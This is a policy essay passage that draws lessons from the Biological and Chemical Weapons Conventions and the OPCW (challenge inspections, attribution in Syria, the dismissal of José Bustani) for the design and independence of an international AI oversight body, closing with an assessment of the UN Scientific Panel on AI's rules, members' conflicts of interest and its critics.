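Many arms control specialists conclude from the Soviet programme that a ban without an institution invites cheating. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five international security agreements and judged that the lack of verification had undermined the BWC. South Africa, a party to the treaty since 1975, also ran a secret chemical and biological programme in the 1980s. Five agreements are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides verification, but it is hard to argue that the BWC made cheating difficult.

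Sceptics reply that inspectors would probably not have exposed the Soviet programme. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites under a private arrangement between the three governments. They came away convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but their hosts had an innocent explanation for nearly everything and the visitors couldn't prove their case. A formal inspection might have gone the same way and ended by clearing the Soviet Union. The United States made roughly this argument in 2001, when it said that weak verification can be worse than none because it gives false confidence.

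Outsiders or insiders often discover secret programmes before inspectors do, though both sides tend to assume that discovery is the inspectors' job. An Iranian opposition group, for example, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Wasil and colleagues recount how the International Atomic Energy Agency followed up by sending inspectors to Iran, who found violations and reported them to the Security Council. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the American government had a strong lead but no one to give it to. A standing team of epidemiologists with a right to visit might have drawn Meselson's map in 1979. The Soviet government could have refused to let them in, but a refusal would also have been informative.

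The other defence of the BWC is that the ban has worked as a norm, a shared belief that biological weapons are unacceptable. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many experts feared, and CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit. Guterres also says that it has helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years. But James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that governments have reasons to avoid biological weapons with or without a treaty, because the weapons are unpredictable and may infect the side that uses them. We can't tell who is right, because we don't know what would have happened without the BWC. The norm probably did some good, since even the Soviet Union thought its biological weapons programme worth hiding, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from running one.

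The argument about detection matters less for a body that would challenge the AI community's priorities than for an arms inspectorate, because researchers and companies mostly don't hide what they neglect. The lesson that does apply is that the convention suffered from lacking some features of a permanent body. It had no secretariat until 2006, so when negotiations failed in 2001, they left behind a text and a dormant mandate but no staff to keep working on verification, and members took 21 years to put it back on the agenda.

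### The case against permanence

Permanent bodies have faults of their own. Their work can drift towards whatever staff and members find comfortable, and they can put their own survival first. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, and when vaccines had largely beaten the disease it took up birth defects instead of closing. That turned out rather well, but it shows how reluctant a working organisation is to declare its job finished. The temptation to carry on would be stronger for a body whose job is to object, because its staff would put their own jobs at risk if they concluded that AI researchers had their priorities about right.

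A body's mandate can also remain after its work is done. The UN's Trusteeship Council, which supervised territories on their way to self-government, suspended its operations in 1994, when it had no territories left to supervise. It still formally exists because abolishing it would require amending the UN Charter. An AI oversight body's mandate could become outdated far sooner.

The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a body on a set date unless its members renew it. A milder option is a review clause, which requires members to examine the body at set intervals but lets it continue unless they decide to close it. The working group's October 2025 draft contains both. Members have so far had to renew the support unit's mandate at each review conference, but under the draft it would continue unless they decided otherwise. They would have to renew the scientific mechanism at the next review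 conference. In February 2026, delegates were still divided over whether the new mechanisms should lapse by default. In August they agreed that the review conference would decide whether to renew the scientific one, but still disputed the words "by consensus".

If renewing a body requires consensus, a single government can close it by objecting, whereas if closing it requires consensus, a single government can keep it open even when it is useless. One government's objection closed the panel of experts that the Security Council created in 2009 to monitor the sanctions on North Korea. The Council had renewed the panel every year, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, which thirteen of the fifteen members supported, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force with no panel to monitor them.

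Sunset clauses cause trouble even where a majority vote is enough to renew an agency. Texas has set expiry dates for most of its state agencies since 1977, and legislators have used them to close or merge dozens. In 2017 a bill to extend five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, stalled in a fight over unrelated laws, and the governor had to call a special session to save them.

A review clause is therefore the safer choice for a small advisory body, and closing the body should require a large majority rather than consensus. Outsiders should carry out the review. Expiry dates are still useful for the body's experts and temporary groups. Under the BWC drafts, experts would leave after two terms at most and temporary groups would exist "for a specific time", so the people and the topics would change while the institution stayed. Some useless bodies would survive under this rule,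 but a few unneeded officials cost little, and the BWC's members have shown how long it can take to rebuild an institution, or even to start. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that if the current talks fail, members will be back where they were in 2021.

The case for making members renew a body grows stronger as the body gains power. It would be much stronger for an agency that could order a company to stop training a model, because such an agency might do serious harm if it drifted from its purpose or fell under one government's influence.

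## Inspection on demand: lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has most of what reformers have wanted for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It employs inspectors, runs its own laboratory and has members who are willing to outvote one another. But no government seems ever to have used the challenge inspection, the strongest power in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The OPCW's power to name who carried out a chemical attack is not in the treaty's text. Members added that power in 2018, 21 years after the treaty came into force, and investigators have used it repeatedly.

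### How the OPCW works

All 193 member states have a seat in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year in The Hague, approves the budget and decides the most important questions. Delegates try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide substantive matters.

The 41-seat Executive Council supervises the organisation between conferences. Members elect it by region for two-year terms and reserve some seats for countries with large chemical industries. The Technical Secretariat, a permanent staff of about 500, handles members' declarations and carries out the inspections. A Director-General leads the Secretariat, with advice from a board of scientists. Members voted the first Director-General out of office in 2002.

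Members approved a budget of about €83 million for 2026, including about €33 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). Richer countries pay more, so the organisation depends heavily on a few of them. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the OPCW was missing about €21 million, a quarter of the year's money, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. The OPCW has far more money than the BWC's support unit, but a single large contributor can still halt its work by not paying in full.

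### Routine inspections and the ban by purpose

Most OPCW inspections involve no accusation. As India's National Authority for the CWC explains in *Fundamental Provisions*, each member declares any chemical weapons and related facilities it has had since 1946, along with plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors then visit declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate.

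The treaty sorts the chemicals that matter most into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds those with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used in inks but is also a direct precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors also visit plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

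In 2025 inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were to plants that make unlisted chemicals and 70 were to plants with chemicals on the treaty's schedules. Another 210 visits are planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The 2027 figure was normal before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Indian delegation to the OPCW in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so most go years without a visit. The system relies on companies mostly telling the truth, and the chemical industry's support for the treaty makes that easier to count on.

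The schedules determine what countries routinely declare and where inspectors go, but the ban is much wider. Like the BWC's, it depends on purpose, so it can cover any toxic chemical and its ingredients. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because industry uses huge amounts of it, but dropping a cylinder of it on a village makes it a chemical weapon.

Members don't have to amend the treaty each time a new poison appears. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog that chemists once studied as a painkiller. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX but isn't on any of the treaty's schedules. The Director-General at the time replied that any toxic chemical, whether from an animal or a laboratory, counts as a chemical weapon if someone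 uses it to kill or harm people.

Inspectors still need lists, however, and lists go out of date. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The attack broke the treaty even though Novichok agents were not yet listed in Schedule 1. Members did not agree to add them until November 2019, and the routine checks for Schedule 1 chemicals did not cover them until the change took effect in 2020. A ban on AI for harmful purposes would have the same limit, because its enforcers would still have to decide which models and data centres to inspect, and keep updating that list.

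### A challenge inspection, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate procedure for cases in which one member thinks another is cheating. Under Article IX, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not. Only member states can start one, which excludes the Director-General, the Council, scientists and journalists.

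The accuser sends its request to the Director-General and the Council at the same time. It must describe the site, explain the suspicion and supply the information behind it. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all Council members, or 31 out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, so 11 members can ensure that it does just by abstaining. The BWC's practice of consensus is nearly the reverse, because a single objection can block action.

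The remaining deadlines are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of the treaty's verification annex. Suppose Country A suspects that Country B is making a nerve agent at a pesticide plant that B has never declared. Suppose also that the Director-General waits for the Council's 12 hours to run out before telling B. If everyone takes as long as the treaty allows, the inspection goes like this:

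| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | A sends its request to the Director-General and the Council |
| Monday, 09:00 | The Director-General has acknowledged the request |
| Monday, 20:00 | The Council's time to stop the inspection runs out, and the Director-General tells B which site the inspectors want to see |
| Tuesday, 08:00 | The inspectors land in B, after the minimum 12 hours' notice |
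| Tuesday, 20:00 | B starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Wednesday, 08:00 | B accepts the boundary that A has drawn around the site or proposes a wider one |
| Wednesday, 20:00 | The inspectors reach the boundary, where they can watch the exits and sample air and soil |
| Saturday, 20:00 | B lets the inspectors inside, 108 hours after they landed |
| The next Wednesday, 08:00 | The inspectors leave after 84 hours, unless B has agreed to a longer stay |

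B has up to five days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors in. That is long enough to scrub a room and perhaps to carry small items out, because inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. But chemical traces can last for years. British chemists found breakdown products of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. The deadlines are also tighter at most sites that B has declared. There, inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours of landing and get in after a briefing of at most three hours.

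B doesn't have to show the inspectors everything. To protect military and commercial secrets, the Convention provides for managed access, in which B and the inspectors negotiate how much the inspectors see of each part of the site. B may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit the inspectors to a certain share of the buildings, which they pick at random, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. In return, B must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has concealed is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

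B may also restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. This protects a company's formulas, but inspectors would then miss an unlisted poison such as epibatidine. AI inspectors would face a similar trade-off. A developer could let them run an agreed test on one of its models and take away only the result, which would protect the model but reveal nothing the test wasn't designed to find.

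The inspectors submit a preliminary report within three days of returning to base and a final report, with their view of how well B cooperated, within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then considers whether B broke the treaty and whether A abused its right to request an inspection. If A did, the Council considers whether A should pay some of the cost.

Governments need domestic laws to get international inspectors into private property. In the United States, the rules of BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, allow officials to post written notice of an inspection at the site if they cannot deliver it to the owner. An AI treaty would need similar laws, since private companies own most of the important sites.

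### Why nobody has asked for one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty came into force. None seems to have done so since. The OPCW must still stay ready. In May 2025, for instance, 13 inspectors practised in Slovakia with live chemical agents. But 51 governments had not named an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not provided the radio frequencies that inspectors could use, probably because they did not expect an inspection.

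Deterrence may partly explain why challenge inspections have gone unused. A government that expects to be inspected may decide not to cheat, and then nobody needs to request an inspection. But the procedure would also go unused if governments had stopped taking it seriously. Syria's government hid part of its chemical arsenal and used chemical weapons for years while it was a member of the convention, so the threat of a challenge inspection didn't deter everyone.

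Governments may also fear retaliation. A country that receives inspectors can quickly respond by requesting an inspection of its accuser's most sensitive military laboratory. This explanation is plausible, but there is little public evidence that fear of retaliation has decided any particular case, since officials rarely explain why they didn't request an inspection. Managed access should also limit how much a retaliatory inspection could reveal.

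The fear of a failed accusation is easier to justify. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site is hiding a weapons programme, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if the programme existed. The chance of finding proof is 35%. In the other 65% of cases, the inspectors find no proof and the accused country announces that they have cleared it, although the chance that it is guilty is still about 54%. The accuser has also revealed some of its intelligence. The American and British experts who visited Soviet biological weapons sites in 1991 had a similar experience. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that turned out not to exist, must have made governments more cautious.

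Members probably haven't used challenge inspections mainly because they have easier alternatives. They have asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions instead, including in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. A country that thinks it has been attacked can invite experts to its own territory, so no country has to be forced to admit them. OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times and confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot control agent that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. But experts on these visits can't inspect the factory or depot that the chemical came from.

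Under Article IX, a member government can also demand an explanation from another member through the Council, and that member must answer within ten days. The five European governments that announced the findings about Navalny used this procedure with Russia on 5 March 2026, and Russia responded on 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). If the answer is inadequate, the questioner can ask for more, and the Council may have experts examine the evidence. A questioner who is still dissatisfied can ask for a special session of the Council.

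This procedure is close to a duty to reply, meaning an obligation to answer an objection in public, by a deadline and with reasons. The main difference is that the answer goes to governments and need not be public. The procedure is a better model than the challenge inspection for a body that would question the AI community's priorities, because asking a question takes little effort, a mistaken question does little harm and nobody has to enter a building.

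The view that governments had better options than a challenge inspection is hardest to defend in the case of Syria. Researchers had documented at least 336 chemical attacks in its civil war, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), yet no government requested an inspection. However, other investigators were already working there, and a team visiting a Syrian base during the war would have depended for its safety on the government it was investigating.

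Only governments can decide to use the procedure, and they have other interests to protect. This has limited the response to serious allegations that chemical weapons were used in Sudan's civil war. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" there and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request for further work. Trained inspectors therefore remain in The Hague, where they can do little except follow the allegations.

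If only governments could start an AI body's inquiries, it would probably be idle even more often, because few governments would want to accuse a country that supplies their chips and cloud computing. The staff should be able to open an inquiry themselves, at least when they can work from public information. They might pursue their favorite issues or single out unpopular targets. One remedy, based on the Council's voting rule, is to let the staff begin an inquiry unless a large majority of members votes to stop it.

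### Syria and the power to name a culprit

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria had joined the CWC under a US-Russian deal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 an international operation had shipped them out of the country. The OPCW won the 2013 Nobel Peace Prize. Chemical attacks in Syria continued, many of them with chlorine.

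The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission for Syria in 2014, but its investigators could only establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who. They could report that witnesses had heard a helicopter just before a chlorine attack, but they could not conclude that the government was responsible, even though the rebels had no helicopters. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify the culprits. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal, and the team closed.

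Russia has no veto at the OPCW. In June 2018, three months after the Salisbury poisoning, Britain and its allies called a special session of the Conference. Members voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. That was 77% of the votes cast, and the decision needed two thirds. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame.

The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first findings in April 2020. It concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). In later reports it blamed the Syrian government for a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015. Its fifth report, in January 2026, found that a helicopter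 controlled by a Syrian air force unit had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. The team bases its conclusions on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

Two former inspectors disputed the OPCW fact-finding mission's report on Douma, and Russia emphasized the documents that leaked. The OPCW's attribution team later examined and rejected the theory that someone had staged the attack. The team's published reasoning was unlikely to persuade people who already distrusted the OPCW, but others could at least check it.

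Naming Syria as the culprit in the Lataminah attacks had modest consequences. OPCW members told Syria to declare the facilities behind the attacks, and when it did not, they suspended its voting rights in April 2021. The OPCW cannot arrest or fine anyone, and the Syrian government stayed in office until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

When Syria's new government let inspectors back in, the OPCW already had a long list of questions. Since 2014 it had recorded 26 gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration, which the old government had amended 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. A body that had disbanded after the 2014 operation would have had no such record to start from. Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open in March 2026, and more than 100 locations may have played some part in the weapons programme. Inspectors had visited 20 of them in a year and received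 more than 50,000 pages of documents. In May they found intact munitions at sites that the old government had never disclosed. In August they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that this was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

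Even a friendly host can make an inspector's job difficult. In January 2026 a team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders and found them gone, although the OPCW had asked the authorities not to move them. Officials said someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, and the government promised to investigate.

In July 2026 the Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, on a proposal with 67 sponsors (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Inspectors now have the access that the old government obstructed for eleven years, but they may not have the money to use it. In October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A month later Deutsch reported that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction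 of munitions in Syria.

The 2018 vote is encouraging for anyone who wants to start an AI body with modest powers. When the Security Council's team closed, OPCW members replaced it within about seven months, because they already had investigators and laboratories and could outvote the objectors. BWC members had no such organisation in 2001. The founders of an AI body could likewise leave its most contentious powers out of the first agreement, provided the agreement lets a large majority of members add those powers later.

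But members who add a power in response to a crisis may limit it to that crisis. The attribution team's mandate covers only Syria. In Ukraine, OPCW experts can confirm that CS was present on the battlefield, but they can't investigate who used it unless members give them a new mandate. Governments might also be reluctant to join an AI body whose powers a majority could later expand against their wishes. Russia complained bitterly about the 2018 decision but stayed in the OPCW. A government that had not yet joined an AI body could object much more easily, by staying out.

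## What independence requires: appointment, removal, money and information

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can outvote a powerful government, and they did so to gain the power to name the culprits behind chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2002 they used the same voting rule to dismiss their Director-General because the organisation's largest contributor wanted him gone. A body that criticised AI companies and the governments that host them could expect similar pressure.

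### The parts of independence

An overseer is independent if the people it might criticise can't reward or punish it for its conclusions. They could do so by choosing its members, removing them, paying for its work, controlling the information it needs or offering its members jobs. Past jobs matter too, since people often keep friends and habits of thought from their last employer, and sometimes shares in it.

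The power to appoint usually includes the power not to reappoint. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) until 2002. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The American government later backed Rajendra Pachauri of India, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. Many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world, so Watson might have lost even without the memo. Either way, he had no grounds for complaint, because nobody has a right to a second term. Limiting members to a single long term would remove this pressure, but it would also make them think sooner about their next job.

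Control over pay and information can compromise a body even when its members are honest. The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War borrowed most of its experts from governments, which kept paying them, and relied on some of those governments for intelligence. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's eavesdropping for its own spying. That December, the Security Council replaced the commission with one whose inspectors were UN employees.

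It also matters whom a body is independent of. A national laboratory may be independent of companies but depend entirely on one government. The IPCC takes no money from oil companies, but governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. A body can also depend on the organisation that houses it, which may have its own programmes and donors to protect.

Independence from the field's own opinion is harder to secure. A committee of tenured professors could be free of companies, governments and the UN and still share the assumptions of the researchers it was meant to question, because its members trained with those researchers and want their respect. This can happen without anyone pressuring them. Independence from the field is probably the most important kind for a body meant to challenge the AI community's priorities, and rules about money do the least to protect it.

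### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In 2000, a year before his term ended, members unanimously reappointed him for a second term, due to run until May 2005. In early 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall him. When that failed, it asked him to resign, and he refused.

The American case was mainly about competence. The State Department accused Bustani of mismanaging money, demoralising the staff, picking fights with member states and seeking roles for the OPCW that went beyond its job. The OPCW was short of money and had cut back its inspections, which Bustani blamed on governments that paid late, including the United States.

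Bustani said the real reason was Iraq. He had been urging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened its territory to OPCW inspectors, and he believed this would weaken the American argument for an invasion. In 2018 he told The Intercept that John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, had come to his office, given him 24 hours to leave and said he knew where Bustani's sons lived. Bolton had told The New York Times in 2013 that he offered Bustani a dignified exit, and that Bustani lost his job through incompetence.

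Both accounts could be partly right, since a poor manager can still lose his job for some other reason. It's also unclear how much difference Iraq's membership would have made. Iraq readmitted UN weapons inspectors in November 2002, and the United States still invaded four months later.

In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani, but fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. It then sought a special session of the full Conference. The United States paid 22% of the budget and threatened to withhold its money if Bustani stayed, so delegates had to consider whether the organisation could survive if he did. On 22 April, 48 members voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions didn't count, so the motion passed with 87% of the vote, although only a third of the OPCW's 145 members had supported it.

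The convention forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence him. But it has no rules on how, or on what grounds, members may dismiss him.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for dozens of international organisations. The OPCW argued that the judges could not review a political decision by its member states. In July 2003 the judges ruled that they could, and that the dismissal was unlawful. They found the stated reasons for it extremely vague and said Bustani had been denied the procedural protection he was due. In their view, a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure only if members cannot end it whenever they like. They awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in damages.

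The ruling came fifteen months after the vote. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, had been doing it for a year. Compensating Bustani couldn't undo the effect on the organisation, because its later heads all knew that the first had lost his job.

The founders of an AI body could write the grounds for removal into its charter, limit them to serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and have outside investigators establish the facts before anyone votes. In Bustani's case, an investigation would have shown whether the complaints about his management were true. The founders could also count abstentions as votes against dismissal. If dismissing Bustani had required two thirds of all OPCW members, 97 would have had to support it, about twice as many as did. Such a rule would sometimes keep a bad manager in office, but only until the end of a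 fixed term.

### The UN AI Panel's rules

The UN AI Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is the closest thing the AI field has to a standing independent body. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to review existing research without recommending policies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, limits the panel to non-military matters. When Russia asked about military uses of AI in June 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio replied that the panel's mandate was to avoid them, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel therefore can't study how AI might affect a decision to use nuclear weapons, but it can cover cyberattacks by criminals.

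The resolution answers some questions about independence in detail and others not at all:

| Question | The panel's rules |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. At most two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN |
| Who can remove them? | The resolution has no clause on removal, though general UN rules on experts' conduct apply |
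| Who pays? | The UN supports the panel from existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public |
| Who controls the information? | Members use existing research and may consult outside experts, but they have no right to demand anything from a company |
| Where have members worked, and where may they go next? | Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. There is no rule on later jobs |

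The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the members' disclosures. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may decide on the panel's future at a review in its 2027–28 session, before the first members' terms end in February 2029. Governments have no clear way to remove one troublesome member, but they could soon close the whole panel. Its first full annual report is due in May 2027, a few months before that session opens.

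More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. American delegates called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although two of its members are American. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but was worried that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls.

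Governments had already argued about how much influence they should have. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. It would have given countries that build little AI some say over what the panel studied, but also countries with something to hide. In the end the resolution asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. There was much wider agreement that the panel should be independent of large technology companies.

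Governments also left out the rules of procedure because they couldn't agree on them. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest and approve reports. Oweke explains that the UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves and then apply them to their colleagues. This gives the panel unusual freedom from governments, but the people writing the conflict-of-interest rules may have conflicts themselves.

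The panel is also not fully independent of the UN. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for AI work and money. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* says, however, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. The three people who helped edit and draft the July 2026 report answered to the panel, not the UN, on its content.

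Other parts of the UN are closer to industry. In the week of the report's release, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, was preparing to launch a separate AI commission. Common Dreams reported that Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs the commission and that Amazon's is a member. The agency also lends staff to the panel's secretariat, and Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the panel. None of this breaks a rule, but if the panel criticised Salesforce, it would be criticising the employer of one of its members and a partner of the agency that lends it staff.

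A few donors fund the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its preliminary report, the panel (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But at the June meeting where governments questioned the co-chairs about independence, Bengio asked the governments to keep paying for the panel's retreats.

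### Members with ties to AI companies

Four of the forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI work mainly for large American technology firms. *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Not all of them work closely with the most contentious products. Tadesse, for instance, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and nonprofits. Oweke still doubts that the panel can keep company influence out, and notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

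Four of the panel's forty members can't control it, but they may have more influence in its smaller groups. The members divided themselves into seven working groups, an average of fewer than six people each if every member joined one. Bengio told the General Assembly that members ranked and chose the groups where they could contribute most. He did not describe a rule barring a developer's employee from the group that assesses AI models, although he said every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

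At the same meeting, the European Union's delegate asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, since many members have ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, cited the variety of the members, their service as individuals, continuing contact with every region, and collective drafting in which any member can challenge the wording. These measures help prevent one person from slipping in a favourable sentence, but they don't settle what Barral should do when the panel discusses Google DeepMind.

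In September, an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). A tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding. However, the panel had published no declarations of members' interests with its July report, so readers had no official record to check the claim against.

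Such ties are common because much of the money for AI safety research comes from a small group of donors. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI systems. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Bengio has not gone easy on either company. If donors like these influence researchers, they are more likely to affect which risks seem most urgent than which company looks good. A list of members' shareholdings would not reveal that influence.

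### Critics of the July report

The panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes its definition of AI for leaving out the people who build it. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union restored the reference to design in its AI Act, and the panel removed it again, describing AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that such language shifts lawmakers' attention from the company to the machine, and attributes it partly to Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its designers don't expect.

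This is weak evidence that companies influenced the panel. The OECD had removed humans from its definition three years earlier, and Salvaggio acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". On the day the report was released, Bengio told reporters that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives", according to UN Transcripts. The panel also wrote at length about the concentration of AI in a few firms, and a commentary in Tech Policy Press credited it with addressing this more directly than earlier UN documents on AI. Still, lawmakers often copy definitions, and those who copy this one will also leave humans out.

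A more serious complaint is about the panel's choice of topics. Tucker and colleagues observe that frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the membership. They don't doubt those members' integrity. In October, three of the same critics made a related objection in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* to the panel's first thematic brief, which was about an incident at OpenAI.

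The panel's sources raise the same problem. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Relying on a careful review of the evidence is reasonable, but governments that see the two reports agree may give the panel's more weight than it deserves.

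In the panel's defence, most of its seven working groups dealt with society rather than frontier models. Its report covers child sexual abuse material, languages that AI serves badly and the effects of AI on jobs. The panel also said that it had not tried to cover everything.

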